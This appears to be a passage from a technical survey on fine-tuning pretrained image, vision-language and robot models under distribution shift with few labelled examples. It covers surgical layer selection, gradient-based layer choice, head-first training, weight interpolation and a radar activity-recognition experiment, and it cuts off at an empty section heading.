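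This scale of severity is based on appearance, but the tasks also differ in difficulty, so it does not isolate the effect of appearance on accuracy. For example, the X-ray labels come from automatic analysis of written reports, and one image can show several diseases. Some of the low accuracy on ChestX may therefore be due to the labels rather than the distance from ImageNet.

Later work kept the four collections but changed the starting point. *Mind the Discriminability Trap in Source-Free Cross-domain Few-shot Learning* (2026) uses no source dataset and fine-tunes CLIP and two newer pretrained models directly on the few target images. *Reviving In-domain Fine-tuning Methods for Source-Free Cross-domain Few-shot Learning* (2026) also compares methods on the four collections, with one and five images per class. These experiments test how to adapt a general model with almost no data, rather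 than how much miniImageNet helps with X-rays, so they cannot show what a separate source dataset would add. The original order of the collections may also no longer match their distance from the training data, because models like CLIP have learned from a far wider range of images.

The range of target datasets has also widened. *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning via Multi-View Collaborative Optimization with Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces a benchmark of seven datasets, including one with 40 classes of skin disease and another with 12 classes of tissue images. The benchmark provides 1 to 16 training images per class.

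### Whether the order of old data helps

Old data often arrive in sequence, such as yearly batches of hospital records. If the world changes gradually, recent batches should resemble present data more than early ones do. Hanneke and Kpotufe proved that a ranking of datasets by closeness to the target can help in theory, and time order seems to provide such a ranking without extra work.

Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2024), in *Seq-to-Final*, tested whether existing methods benefit from it. They built four-step sequences from CIFAR images, with a new change at each step and 20,000 images in total, 4,000 of them from the final step. They also used Portraits, a real collection of American yearbook photographs from 1930 to 2013, which they divided into eight periods. The task there is to classify gender. The table shows accuracy at the final step, averaged over 12 network designs.

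| Changes, in order | Final data only | All data pooled | Pooled history, then final data | One step after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, reversed labels, rotation | 54% | 51% | 58% | 59% |
| Rotation, noise, reversed labels | 54% | 19% | 61% | 61% |
| Rotation that depends on class, three times | 59% | 57% | 63% | 63% |
| Red tint, three times | 55% | 65% | 67% | 66% |
| New subtypes, three times | 40% | 48% | 51% | 53% |
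| Portraits | 82% | 86% | 89% | 94% |

The methods in the last two columns both use full fine-tuning, but one first trains the network on all the old data together, while the other trains it on each batch in order. Their results on the artificial sequences differ by at most two percentage points, which Ji and colleagues treat as a tie. More elaborate methods that use the order did no better.

Training in order was not necessary for good results on Portraits either. It had a five-point lead there, but another method reached 93% with pooled history by first training only the last layer on the final data and then the whole network.

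The old data were useful even when their labels were wrong for the final step. The first two sequences end with the same kind of images and labels, but pooling all the data gave 51% accuracy in the first and 19% in the second. This is probably because only the final images are rotated in the first sequence, so the rotation indicates which labels apply, whereas in the second the labels change while the images stay the same, and the 4,000 images with new labels are outnumbered. Training on the old data first and the final data afterwards avoided this conflict and raised accuracy to 61%, seven points more than training on the final data alone. Training only the last layer at first, and then the whole network, raised it to 64%.

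On the artificial sequences, the advantage of fine-tuning with old data over using the final data alone was smallest (four or five points) when the last change was a rotation, and largest (11 to 13 points) when it was new subtypes or a red tint, which leaves two of the three colour channels unchanged. But 4,000 final images are about 400 per class on CIFAR-10, far more than the handful MixPro is meant for. The most recent batches might matter more when only a few current examples are labelled, but Ji and colleagues did not test that case.

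## Choosing which layers to update

Last-layer retraining can correct a model's reliance on a spurious correlation because the network's features are sound and it only weights them wrongly. Other shifts affect other layers. For example, grain in a photograph disrupts the pixel patterns that the early layers detect, but the later layers might still work perfectly if they received a clean signal. When a shift affects only one stage of the network, retraining just that stage can work better than retraining everything, at least when there are few labeled examples from the target distribution. However, the right stage is hard to identify, and some shifts affect several at once.

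### Surgical fine-tuning

Lee and colleagues divide a network into consecutive blocks of layers. They fine-tune one block at a time on a small labelled target set and freeze the others, starting each time from the same source-trained weights. For comparison, they also fine-tune all the weights. For each option, they try several learning rates and keep the version with the highest accuracy on held-out target labels. Most of their networks are ResNets, a standard design for images, with three or four blocks followed by a final linear layer.

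The table gives target accuracy for seven shifts. "Best part" is the block or final layer that did best on held-out target labels. Entity-30 is another BREEDS task, with thirty broad classes of objects.

| Shift | Unadapted | All weights | Best part | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (corruptions) | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | First block |
| ImageNet-C (corruptions) | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% | First block |
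| Living-17 (new subtypes) | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% | Middle block |
| Entity-30 (new subtypes) | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | Middle block |
| CIFAR-Flip (reversed labels) | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% | Last layer |
| Waterbirds (spurious correlation) | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% | Last layer |
| CelebA (spurious correlation) | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% | Last layer |

The best layers to update are earlier in the network for shifts closer to the input and later for shifts closer to the output. Updating only those layers beats full fine-tuning by the widest margin when the labels are reversed. Swapping the last layer's weights for class 0 with those for class 9, those for class 1 with those for class 8, and so on corrects for this shift exactly. Full fine-tuning also changes features that didn't need correcting.

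Some of the other leads are small, such as the 0.4-point lead on Living-17, which is less than the standard error of the full fine-tuning result. When Lee and colleagues started from CLIP instead of a ResNet, however, tuning only the third of four blocks reached 86.1% on the same task, compared with 77.3% for full fine-tuning. The unadapted scores on Waterbirds and CelebA are below the 50% that guessing would give on a balanced two-class set, so those two rows probably show accuracy on the worst-classified group.

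The corruption experiments used only the highest of the five severity levels. They support tuning the first block under severe corruption, but they did not test whether the best block changes with severity.

#### When the advantage shrinks

Freezing layers protects a model from overfitting a small sample, so it should help less as the number of labels grows. On CIFAR-10-C, tuning the first block already helped with one labelled image per class, and its advantage over full fine-tuning shrank as more images were added. Lee and colleagues expect training more layers to work better when target data are plentiful.

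The training algorithm also matters. Lee and colleagues adapted CLIP to two natural shifts, using either plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. One shift was to tissue images from a new hospital, with 100 labelled images plus another 100 for choosing settings. The other was to satellite images of Africa, with 62 labelled images, one for each kind of land use.

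| What they trained | Hospital, SGD | Hospital, AdamW | Satellite, SGD | Satellite, AdamW | Satellite, larger CLIP, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.2% | 96.2% | 35.5% | 41.7% | 50.3% |
| All weights | 92.3% | 96.4% | 38.9% | 29.2% | 52.9% |
| Input embedding | 95.6% | 96.9% | 36.0% | 41.8% | 50.1% |
| First three blocks | 92.5% | 95.0% | 39.8% | 26.7% | 51.6% |
| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 96.6% | 44.9% | 46.1% | 52.4% |
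| Last layer | 90.1% | 96.7% | 36.9% | 42.6% | 52.3% |

On the hospital images, updating only the best part of the network beat full fine-tuning by just 0.5 points with AdamW, down from 3.3. Much of this drop is because Lee and colleagues also used AdamW for the source training, which raised accuracy before adaptation by ten points and left little room for improvement. With the larger CLIP model, full fine-tuning did slightly better than updating any one part.

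Lee and colleagues summarise these results as smaller gaps under AdamW, but the gap grew for the smaller CLIP on satellite images. It went from 6 points to about 17 because full fine-tuning became unstable and ended below the unadapted model. Training only the last three blocks avoided this, so choosing layers may prevent instability even where it brings no gain when training is stable.

### Why the right layer depends on the shift

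A network with a single neuron is enough to show why the location matters. Its output is

f(x) = v · max(0, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

where b₁ and b₂ form the first layer and v is the last. Suppose the correct rule in the source is y = max(0, x₁), which the network has learned with b₁ = 1, b₂ = 0 and v = 1.

Now suppose the two inputs are swapped in the target. The correct answer becomes max(0, x₂), and setting b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 1 repairs the network. Changing v alone cannot repair it, because the neuron's output still depends only on x₁. For x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1, the network's output is 0 for any v, but the correct answer is 1.

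Suppose instead that the inputs stay the same but the label changes sign, so that y = −max(0, x₁). Setting v = −1 fits the new labels. With v fixed at 1, the output is never negative, so no choice of b₁ and b₂ can fit them.

Lee and colleagues prove two general results for networks with one hidden layer. If each input x becomes Ax for some invertible matrix A and the labels stay the same, a new first layer can always undo the change, but a new last layer sometimes cannot. If every label is multiplied by a constant, the reverse holds. They count blur and changes of brightness among the invertible cases. Random noise is not a fixed linear change of the image, so the theorem does not explain why tuning the first block helped with the four kinds of noise among the fourteen corruptions in their CIFAR-10-C experiments.

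#### Why training everything can do worse

Full fine-tuning can change both layers, so it could make either repair. Lee and colleagues give a separate argument for why it might still do worse, using a simpler network, f(x) = v(b · x), with one hidden unit and no max. One linear rule gives the correct labels in both source and target, and the pretrained network has learned it perfectly on the source. Half of the target inputs resemble source inputs, and the other half lie in new directions perpendicular to every source input. The labelled target sample is large enough to cover the new directions but too small to cover all the source directions.

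If an old direction s appears in none of the target examples, b · s keeps its correct value, because gradient descent changes b only along inputs it trains on. If v stays frozen, the prediction v(b · s) remains correct. If training moves v from 1 to 1.1, the prediction for s becomes 10% too large, and nothing in the sample corrects it.

Full fine-tuning inevitably changes v. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps v² − ‖b‖² constant, so if v ended at its original value, b would also end with its original length. But fitting the new directions requires b to have a particular length, and the random initialization of pretraining gives it that length with probability zero. Lee and colleagues conclude that, with high probability, first-layer tuning reaches zero error on the target while full fine-tuning has a positive error throughout.

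The theorem doesn't quantify that error, which could be tiny. Real networks are also nonlinear and have many hidden units, and their training labels are noisy. Still, the mechanism is plausible and fits the CIFAR-10-C results in one respect. The proof no longer works once the target sample covers all the old directions, and in the experiment the advantage shrank as labels accumulated.

#### Damaging one block on purpose

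Lee and colleagues also added random noise to the weights of one part of a CIFAR-10 network, so they knew where the fault was, and then retrained each part in turn on undamaged images.

| Part retrained | Noise in first block | Noise in second block | Noise in third block | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 37.4% |
| Second block | 68.8% | 92.6% | 46.6% | 61.0% |
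| Third block | 48.0% | 59.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Last layer | 33.7% | 34.8% | 62.0% | 91.8% |
| Everything | 87.8% | 91.9% | 92.0% | 91.3% |

Retraining the damaged part was best or nearly best in every column. Retraining everything scored at most 4.7 points lower, while retraining the wrong part scored up to 65 points lower. When it is unclear which part is damaged, it is therefore safer to train too many layers than too few.

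### Choosing layers by their gradients

Trying every block takes four or five training runs and some labels to compare the results. Lee and colleagues looked for a rule that needs only one run. Their best one uses the relative gradient norm,

RGN = ‖g‖ / ‖θ‖

where θ is one array of weights, such as the filters of a single layer, and g is the gradient of the target loss with respect to them. A high value means that a step of gradient descent would change those weights by a large fraction of their current size. In each epoch (one pass through the target sample), the method rescales the values to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies the learning rate of each array by its value. Layers with a low value are not fully frozen, but they move slowly.

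This rule matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven shifts. Its gain over full fine-tuning was about half the best block's gain on CIFAR-10-C, where it reached 81.4%, and less than a quarter on reversed labels, where it reached 87.7%. On Waterbirds and CelebA it only equalled full fine-tuning. Penalizing changes to the weights, which involves no choice of layers, did slightly better than the rule on CIFAR-10-C (81.7%) but worse on most of the other shifts.

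Another rule froze the layers whose gradients had a low signal-to-noise ratio, meaning the gradients varied a lot relative to their average. It worked acceptably on most shifts but reached only 17.3% on CIFAR-Flip, presumably because it froze the layer that needed retraining.

#### A test by other researchers

In *Exploring Selective Layer Fine-Tuning in Federated Learning*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested versions of both rules. In federated learning, many devices train on their own data and send only weight updates to a central server. Each device in the experiment could train just one or two layers. The image tasks used CLIP, and DomainNet supplied pictures in several styles. The news task used a multilingual language model.

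| Layers trained | CIFAR-10, one | CIFAR-10, two | DomainNet, one | DomainNet, two | News, one | News, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest the output | 93.1% | 93.6% | 87.9% | 88.3% | 69.9% | 77.1% |
| Nearest the input | 27.4% | 32.8% | 13.8% | 18.6% | 40.4% | 40.6% |
| Highest signal-to-noise ratio | 94.5% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 87.7% | 69.1% | 79.9% |
| Highest relative gradient norm | 92.7% | 89.5% | 88.8% | 87.2% | 74.1% | 79.5% |

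Full fine-tuning reached 95.4%, 90.3% and 82.1% on the three tasks. Choosing layers by relative gradient norm clearly beat updating the layers nearest the output on the news task, but it did worse on CIFAR-10, where updating a second layer chosen this way lowered accuracy. Part of this problem may be specific to federated learning, where each device picks its own layers and the choices can conflict. Sun and colleagues propose a method that favours layers with large gradients but penalises disagreement between devices, and it beat both rules on all three tasks.

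The very low scores for the layers nearest the input are compatible with the corruption results, because CLIP had to learn a new task here, whereas Lee and colleagues' networks had to recognise familiar classes in corrupted images. Early layers are still a poor default when the kind of shift is unknown.

### Which parts of a robot policy need changing

Robot policies that take both images and instructions are good for testing whether a shift can be traced to particular parts of a model, because their parts have more distinct jobs than the layers of an image classifier. A vision encoder processes camera images, a language component processes the instruction, and an action head produces the movements. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) studied five such policies, with 93 million to 7 billion parameters.

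To measure how much each region of a policy needs to adapt, they fine-tuned that region alone on demonstrations from the changed environment, 20 per task, and froze the rest. The adaptation cost of region r is the distance its weights moved relative to their original size:

ρ(r) = ‖θ*(r) − θ(r)‖ / ‖θ(r)‖

Here θ(r) are the weights before fine-tuning and θ*(r) are the weights afterwards. Tan and colleagues similarly used movement in normalisation layers as a sign of the size of a shift, and Pochinapeddi and colleagues treated how much of a network must change as a clue to the nature of the shift. The table shows which region had the highest cost in simulation.

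| Shift | What changed | Where the cost was highest |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Tint, contrast, colour, image noise | Vision encoder |
| Instruction | Wording of the command | Language component |
| New objects | Shape, colour and material | Vision encoder and action head |
| Spatial | Clutter and partly hidden workspace | Action head |

Within one policy and shift, the costs of different regions differed by roughly a factor of ten. The pattern was the same in all five policies, although they generate movements in different ways. Each of the 25 combinations of policy and shift (five shifts, the four above plus a combined one) had the same highest-cost region on a second set of simulated tasks. New objects affect two regions, probably because the robot must recognise an unfamiliar shape and grip it differently.

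A region can change a lot without being the source of the problem. For instance, a large language component might learn to compensate for a fault in the vision encoder. Syed and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the cost with the success rate restored by tuning each region alone. The median rank correlation was 0.87, so the cost is a fair guide to where training helps.

#### Predicting the cost from ten observations

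Measuring ρ requires a separate fine-tuning run for every region, which defeats the purpose. Syed and colleagues therefore estimate it from ten unlabelled observations, each consisting of camera images and an instruction, without any fine-tuning. For each region, their diagnostic does the following:

1. It compares the region's internal activations on the new observations with stored statistics from the source data. It multiplies the difference by a measure of how strongly the policy's output depends on the region's weights.
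2. It computes the gradient of a loss that uses the policy's own predictions in place of labels, and scales this by the size of the region. For policies trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units, it also measures how much the activations vary under dropout.
3. It averages the two scores, giving the comparison with the source a weight of e^(−F), where F is a distance between source and target activations.

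The weight is 1 when the activations match, 0.37 at F = 1 and 0.05 at F = 3. So the diagnostic relies on the source comparison under a mild shift and on the gradients under a severe one. This is because the diagnostic uses source data to measure how strongly the output depends on each region, and that measurement may no longer be accurate far from the source.

Within each policy, the ranking of regions by the resulting scores had a median correlation of 0.91 with the measured costs. The source comparison alone reached 0.77 and the gradient score alone 0.82. The distance between average activations reached only 0.40, another sign that the distance between two datasets is a poor guide to how to adapt a model. The 0.91 is weaker evidence than it seems, because each policy has only three to six regions, and a random ordering of three regions is exactly right one time in six. Using one observation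 instead of ten lowered the correlation for the largest policy, OpenVLA-OFT, from 0.96 to 0.71.

#### Spreading the training budget

Syed and colleagues use the scores to distribute LoRA adapters, giving each region trainable parameters roughly in proportion to its score and freezing regions with very low scores. They compared this graded allocation with LoRA of equal rank everywhere ("uniform") and with LoRA only in the region with the highest measured cost. All three had the same number of trainable parameters (16 million for OpenVLA-OFT). The table shows success rates when all four changes occurred together.

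| Policy | Unadapted | Dominant region only | Uniform LoRA | Graded LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 23.4% | 56.1% | 62.4% | 73.4% | 74.6% |
| π0 | 25.2% | 58.4% | 64.8% | 76.3% | 76.8% |
| SmolVLA | 19.8% | 45.2% | 51.4% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| DTP | 21.4% | 43.8% | 49.8% | 61.5% | 62.7% |
| Octo | 18.6% | 41.5% | 47.2% | 57.9% | 58.4% |

Tuning only the dominant region was about six points worse than uniform LoRA for every policy, even though Syed and colleagues had picked the region using the true costs. Surgical fine-tuning relies on most of the network already being right for the target, which is not the case under a combined shift. The result does not refute surgical fine-tuning for simple shifts, because the comparisons under single shifts did not include the dominant-region method. Syed and colleagues also only added adapters to the region, whereas Lee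 and colleagues would have retrained all of it. The result is still relevant in practice, where shifts are often mixtures.

Graded allocation came within three points of full fine-tuning for every policy. Its success depended on where the parameters went. With the same budget but random ranks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded only 42.8% of the time. Freezing too much again did more harm than freezing too little. When Syed and colleagues froze nothing, success fell from 73.4% to 71.0%, within the margin of error, but when they tripled the threshold for freezing, it fell to 65.7%.

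The advantage over uniform LoRA was largest at small budgets and shrank as the budget grew. Uniform LoRA reached 71.2% on OpenVLA-OFT with about twice as many trainable parameters. Careful allocation therefore helps most when memory is limited or there are many sites to adapt to.

#### Results on a physical robot

Syed and colleagues repeated the experiment with OpenVLA-OFT on a real robot arm, using 20 demonstrations for each of six shifts. This time they also used the diagnostic to set the number of trainable parameters. The table shows the number of successes in 30 attempts.

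| Shift | Trainable parameters | Unadapted | Uniform LoRA | Graded LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 37 million | 5 | 20 | 27 | 25 |
| Spatial | 32 million | 4 | 15 | 16 | 19 |
| New objects | 60 million | 5 | 21 | 26 | 24 |
| Reworded instructions | 3.1 million | 5 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| Different grip | 60 million | 0 | 9 | 13 | 11 |
| Mixed | 100 million | 7 | 21 | 25 | 24 |

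The case for choosing which layers to update is clearest with reworded instructions. The budget was so small that uniform LoRA could use only rank 1 in each layer, and it barely improved on the unadapted policy. The graded method used rank 3 in the later layers of the language component and nearly matched full fine-tuning, which trains about 2,400 times as many parameters.

No allocation clearly outperformed the others under the physical spatial shift. AdaLoRA, which adjusts ranks during training, and full fine-tuning each succeeded 19 times, and the graded method succeeded 16 times, a difference that chance could easily explain. In simulation, clutter had left the target object visible, and the policy mainly had to learn new movements around it. In the physical version, something hid the object, and the diagnostic gave moderately high scores to many layers of the vision encoders instead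 of identifying one region. Two shifts labeled "spatial" can therefore need different updates, so the layers to update should be chosen by measurement rather than by the label.

Syed and colleagues also tested the adapted policies in a second scene without further training, for every shift except the spatial one. The graded method succeeded 11 to 23 times out of 30, and full fine-tuning 2 to 11 times. This comparison is probably unfair to full fine-tuning, because every method trained for a fixed ten epochs. In the simulations, full fine-tuning's error on held-out demonstrations started to rise after four epochs, so stopping it earlier might have preserved more of the policy's general ability. The graded method beat the best other adapter method by 2 to 6 successes per scene, a difference too small to be statistically significant in any single scene.

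### An exhaustive test of a layer choice

A rule for choosing layers can look successful only because many other choices would have worked as well. In *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, Pasichnyk (2026) checked this for a rule he had recommended in an earlier version of the paper, which is to retrain the layers where the gradient on misclassified images is largest. His network, a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, has seven groups of layers, and he retrained each of the 35 possible selections of three groups for 30 epochs.

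The combination the rule chose ranked 11th. It reduced the number of errors on the 10,000 test images from 453 to 446. The best combination removed 18 errors, and the worst added 20. A random choice would rank 11th or better 31% of the time, so this result doesn't show that the rule picks combinations better than chance. The rule also had an unfair advantage, because it computed its gradients on the same test images used to score the result.

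Pasichnyk concludes that the gradients are still useful for avoiding harm. The three worst selections all combined layers with small gradients, while selections that included the layer with the largest gradient removed 6.2 errors on average. But the signal is not reliable, because all three of the best selections include the group with the second-smallest gradient, and one of them combines it with the group that has the third-smallest.

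For adaptation, the test is weak evidence either way. It involved no distribution shift, and the network was already about 95% accurate on the data it had been trained for, so no layer was clearly at fault. The best and worst selections differ by less than 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. Their order is also uncertain, because one selection removed 22 errors in an earlier experiment but 9 in this one, and that difference is larger than the gap between first and 11th place. The rule also used the raw size of the gradient, whereas Lee and colleagues divide it by the size of the weights, which can change the ranking considerably.

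His demand that a layer choice beat the alternatives is still reasonable. There are 4,960 ways to choose three layers out of 32, too many to try in a large model. With four or five blocks, one can fine-tune each block separately, fine-tune the whole model in case the shift isn't confined to one block, and compare the results on held-out labeled target data.

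## Full fine-tuning, frozen features or adapters

No single update method is best for every shift, and the labelled target data needed to compare methods often don't exist before training. For example, a hospital may fine-tune a general image model on its own scans and later buy a different scanner. The new scans will be unlike those the model was fine-tuned on, so its performance will depend partly on how much general competence it has kept. Full fine-tuning puts the most competence at risk because it can change every weight. A linear probe leaves the pretrained features unchanged, and adapters such as LoRA fall in between.

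### How fine-tuning distorts features

Kumar and colleagues explain the risk with a linear model whose prediction for an input x is v·(Bx). The matrix B turns the input into features, and v is the head. The pretrained model supplies B, but a new task usually needs a new head, which starts at random numbers or at zero. For a training example with correct answer y, a gradient step changes B in proportion to

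(y − v·Bx) v xᵀ

The factor in brackets is the prediction error, which is large while the head is still poor. Because of the factor xᵀ, the step changes how B maps inputs in the direction of x but not in perpendicular directions. After many steps, the features have changed for inputs like those in the fine-tuning data but not for others. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

For example, suppose each input consists of two numbers, the correct answer is their sum, and pretraining has found the one useful feature, B = (1, 1). In the fine-tuning data, the second number is always zero. A linear probe raises the head v from 0 to 1, which makes the model right for every input. Full fine-tuning changes v and the first entry of B together. As in Lee and colleagues' one-unit network, very small steps keep the difference between their squares constant, so training ends with v at about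 0.79 and the first entry at about 1.27. Their product is 1, so the model fits the fine-tuning data perfectly. But for the input (0, 1) it predicts 0.79 instead of 1, because v fell short of 1 and the second entry of B never changed.

Stopping earlier would not help, since v rises from 0 to 0.79 without reaching 1. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that full fine-tuning has a positive error on shifted data at every moment of training. They assume that the pretrained features are nearly perfect and that the shifted data include directions missing from the fine-tuning data. Their lower bound on this error is larger when the initial head is further from the right one.

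### Training the head first

This suggests training the head on frozen features first and then fine-tuning all the weights. In the example, the first stage sets v to 1, which makes the error zero, so the second stage changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues prove that this works, but only in the case of perfect features, where a linear probe alone would be enough. The evidence for using it on real networks is therefore experimental.

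They fine-tuned pretrained networks on six image datasets and tested them on ten shifted datasets. They chose the settings without using any shifted data. The table shows the averages and the results for six of the ten shifts.

| Test data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe | Head first, then all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as fine-tuning (average of 6) | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
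| Shifted data (average of 10) | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-10.1, a close imitation of CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| STL, after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 85.1% | 90.7% |
| Living-17, new subtypes | 77.8% | 82.2% | 82.6% |
| Entity-30, new subtypes | 60.7% | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Satellite images from other continents | 32.0% | 36.6% | 36.8% |
| DomainNet, from sketches to other styles | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |

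Training the head before fine-tuning the whole model gave the best average accuracy on both the original and the shifted data, and took about as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning. On satellite images from the original continent, however, it was less accurate than full fine-tuning (51.8% versus 56.5%).

The linear probe's average lead of seven points over full fine-tuning comes mostly from three shifts: DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, with gaps of 18 to 24 points. Over the other seven, its lead averages about one point. Full fine-tuning did better on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, the two test sets that most closely imitate the originals. The DomainNet gap may not be due to feature distortion alone, because full fine-tuning also did worse on DomainNet's sketches, which it was trained on.

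Kumar and colleagues also tested the explanation by using the shifted test data to choose the learning rate and the stopping point. Full fine-tuning still averaged only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the linear probe, so training for too long does not fully explain the damage.

The feature measurements support the theory less strongly. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar subtypes by an average of 0.0188 and those of new subtypes by 0.0167. The theory predicts that the features of familiar subtypes move more, but in its linear model the features of some inputs do not move at all, and here the two figures are close. Training the head first reduced both movements to about 0.001, so its benefit may come largely from keeping all the features close to their pretrained values, and less from preventing an uneven change.

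Preserving features helps only if they are good. With an older pretrained network that was 10% less accurate on ImageNet, full fine-tuning beat the linear probe on the new subtypes by 71% to 66%.

*FACT* (2026) still uses head-first training, as the first two phases of a three-phase method for very small labelling budgets. *Fine-Tuning without Distortion* applies the same reasoning to language models, where one can update only a prefix or the embedding layer.

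### Interpolating between the original and fine-tuned weights

Another approach is to fine-tune normally and then go part of the way back. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, take a weighted average of each weight before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Here θ₀ are the original weights, θ₁ are the fine-tuned ones, and α is between 0 and 1. The result is a single network, so it runs no slower than the original or the fine-tuned model. This method, WiSE-FT, needs an original model that can already do the task. CLIP often can, because it learned to match images with captions. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no training on the task.

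The table shows the results for a large CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet.

| Test data | Original CLIP | Full fine-tuning | Interpolation, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 65.4% | 79.9% |

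Fine-tuning made CLIP worse on four of the five shifted datasets. The interpolated model did better than the original CLIP on all four, and it also beat the fine-tuned model on ImageNet itself.

On six further shifts, interpolation improved accuracy over full fine-tuning by 1.7 to 23.2 points, while accuracy on the fine-tuning distribution fell by at most 0.3 points. The gain was 3.5 points on satellite images and 6.2 points on photographs from wildlife cameras in new places. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy was under 30% on both, so interpolation can help even when the original model is inaccurate.

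If only the head has changed, the reason is fairly clear. Averaging two heads on the same features is the same as averaging their class scores. Suppose the original head scores "dog" four points above "cat", and the fine-tuned head scores "cat" one point above "dog". The average favours "dog", the more confident head's choice, by 1.5 points. Wortsman and colleagues found that the original head was more confident on shifted data and the fine-tuned head was more confident on ImageNet. Each head was also generally more accurate on the data where it was more confident.

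When every layer has changed, taking a weighted average of the two networks' weights is no longer the same as averaging their scores. Averaging two networks trained from separate random starting points usually gives chance accuracy. Averaging works here because the fine-tuned network started from the original one. Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high all along the line between the two sets of weights, though no theorem guarantees this.

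Interpolation also makes the result less dependent on training settings. Two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points, but accuracies under shift that differed by as much as 8 points, so validation on ImageNet alone would not have shown which was more accurate under shift. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also reports that extended fine-tuning of CLIP gradually reduced its accuracy on shifted data. Unlike learning rate and training time, α can be changed without retraining. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift.

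#### When interpolation cannot help

If the original model performs at chance level on the task, interpolating back towards its weights has little benefit. A model without a zero-shot head has no complete classifier to interpolate from, although one can train a linear probe and use that as θ₀. If the shift changes the correct labels, moving back towards the original weights may also bring back outdated answers.

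Gains from interpolation also do not simply add to those from other methods. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) combined interpolation with another robust training method and found that accuracy on the original and shifted data might not improve together.

#### Averaging several fine-tuned models

One can also average the weights of several fine-tuned models, which is called a model soup. The greedy version ranks the models by validation accuracy and adds each to the average only if that accuracy rises. The greedy version therefore needs a sizeable validation set, which is rare when labels are scarce.

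*Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (Roschkowski, 2025) avoids that step by averaging the outputs of many small adapters with randomly chosen settings. Each adapter is a small network that corrects the final features of a frozen CLIP or DINOv2 model. The trained adapters can be combined into a single wider one that gives exactly the average output. Roschkowski trained on 2 to 16 examples per class and reports that the average was more accurate, and more robust to shifts, than any individual adapter.

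### A radar experiment in which the ranking reverses

*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Self-Supervised Vision Backbones Survives Distribution Shift in Radar Micro-Doppler* (Chelouche, Dobias et al., 2026) compares full fine-tuning, frozen features and adapters under three shifts. The task is to use radar to recognise activities such as walking, sitting down or falling. Radar measures how fast parts of the body move towards or away from it, and a plot of these speeds over time can be treated as an image. The network is a small version of DINOv3, pretrained on natural photographs without labels.

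For each shift, the experiment had three steps:

1. They trained the network on a source dataset by full fine-tuning or with adapters, or left it as it was.
2. They froze the network and trained a new linear head on ten labelled target examples per class.
3. They tested it on target recordings of other people.

Every method had the same few target labels, so the comparison shows how training on the source affected the features. Without target labels, the best method reached 47.2% on the orientation shift, and on the dataset shift none beat the 29.4% from always predicting the most common activity.

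The age shift was the mildest. The source contained people aged 21 to 44 and the target contained people aged 45 to 98, all recorded with the same radar. In the orientation shift, people in the source moved towards or away from the radar. People in the target moved across its view, so the radar picked up a much narrower range of speeds. The dataset shift changed the radar, the rooms, the signal processing and the people at once.

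The adapters were a variant of LoRA called PiSSA, which splits each weight matrix W into two parts. The part belonging to the largest singular values, which contains the directions in which the layer acts most strongly, becomes the starting value of the trainable product (up to a scaling constant), whereas in standard LoRA this product starts at zero. The other part stays frozen. The two parts initially add up to W, so the model starts out unchanged. The adapters had rank 8 and contained about 3% of the model's weights.

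| What they trained on the source | Age shift | Orientation shift | Dataset shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 82.1% | 81.4% | 30.9% |
| Nothing (frozen features) | 64.7% | 38.2% | 63.9% |
| PiSSA adapters | 77.5% | 83.6% | 66.9% |
| Full fine-tuning minus adapters, in points | +4.6 | −2.2 | −36.0 |

On the dataset shift, full fine-tuning roughly halved the accuracy of the frozen network, a clear case of negative transfer. A fully fine-tuned ResNet-50 did almost as badly, with 33.1% accuracy. The 2.2-point difference on orientation is much less certain because each result is an average of only three training runs, whose scores varied by about a point.

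Frozen features did worst on the orientation shift, so freezing is not always the safe choice. Features learned from photographs probably carry little information about sideways movement in a radar image. The distance between source and target can't explain the failure, because the frozen network was never trained on the source. The frozen network's two scores are also not directly comparable, because the orientation test had nine activities and the dataset test only five.

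#### How far the result reaches

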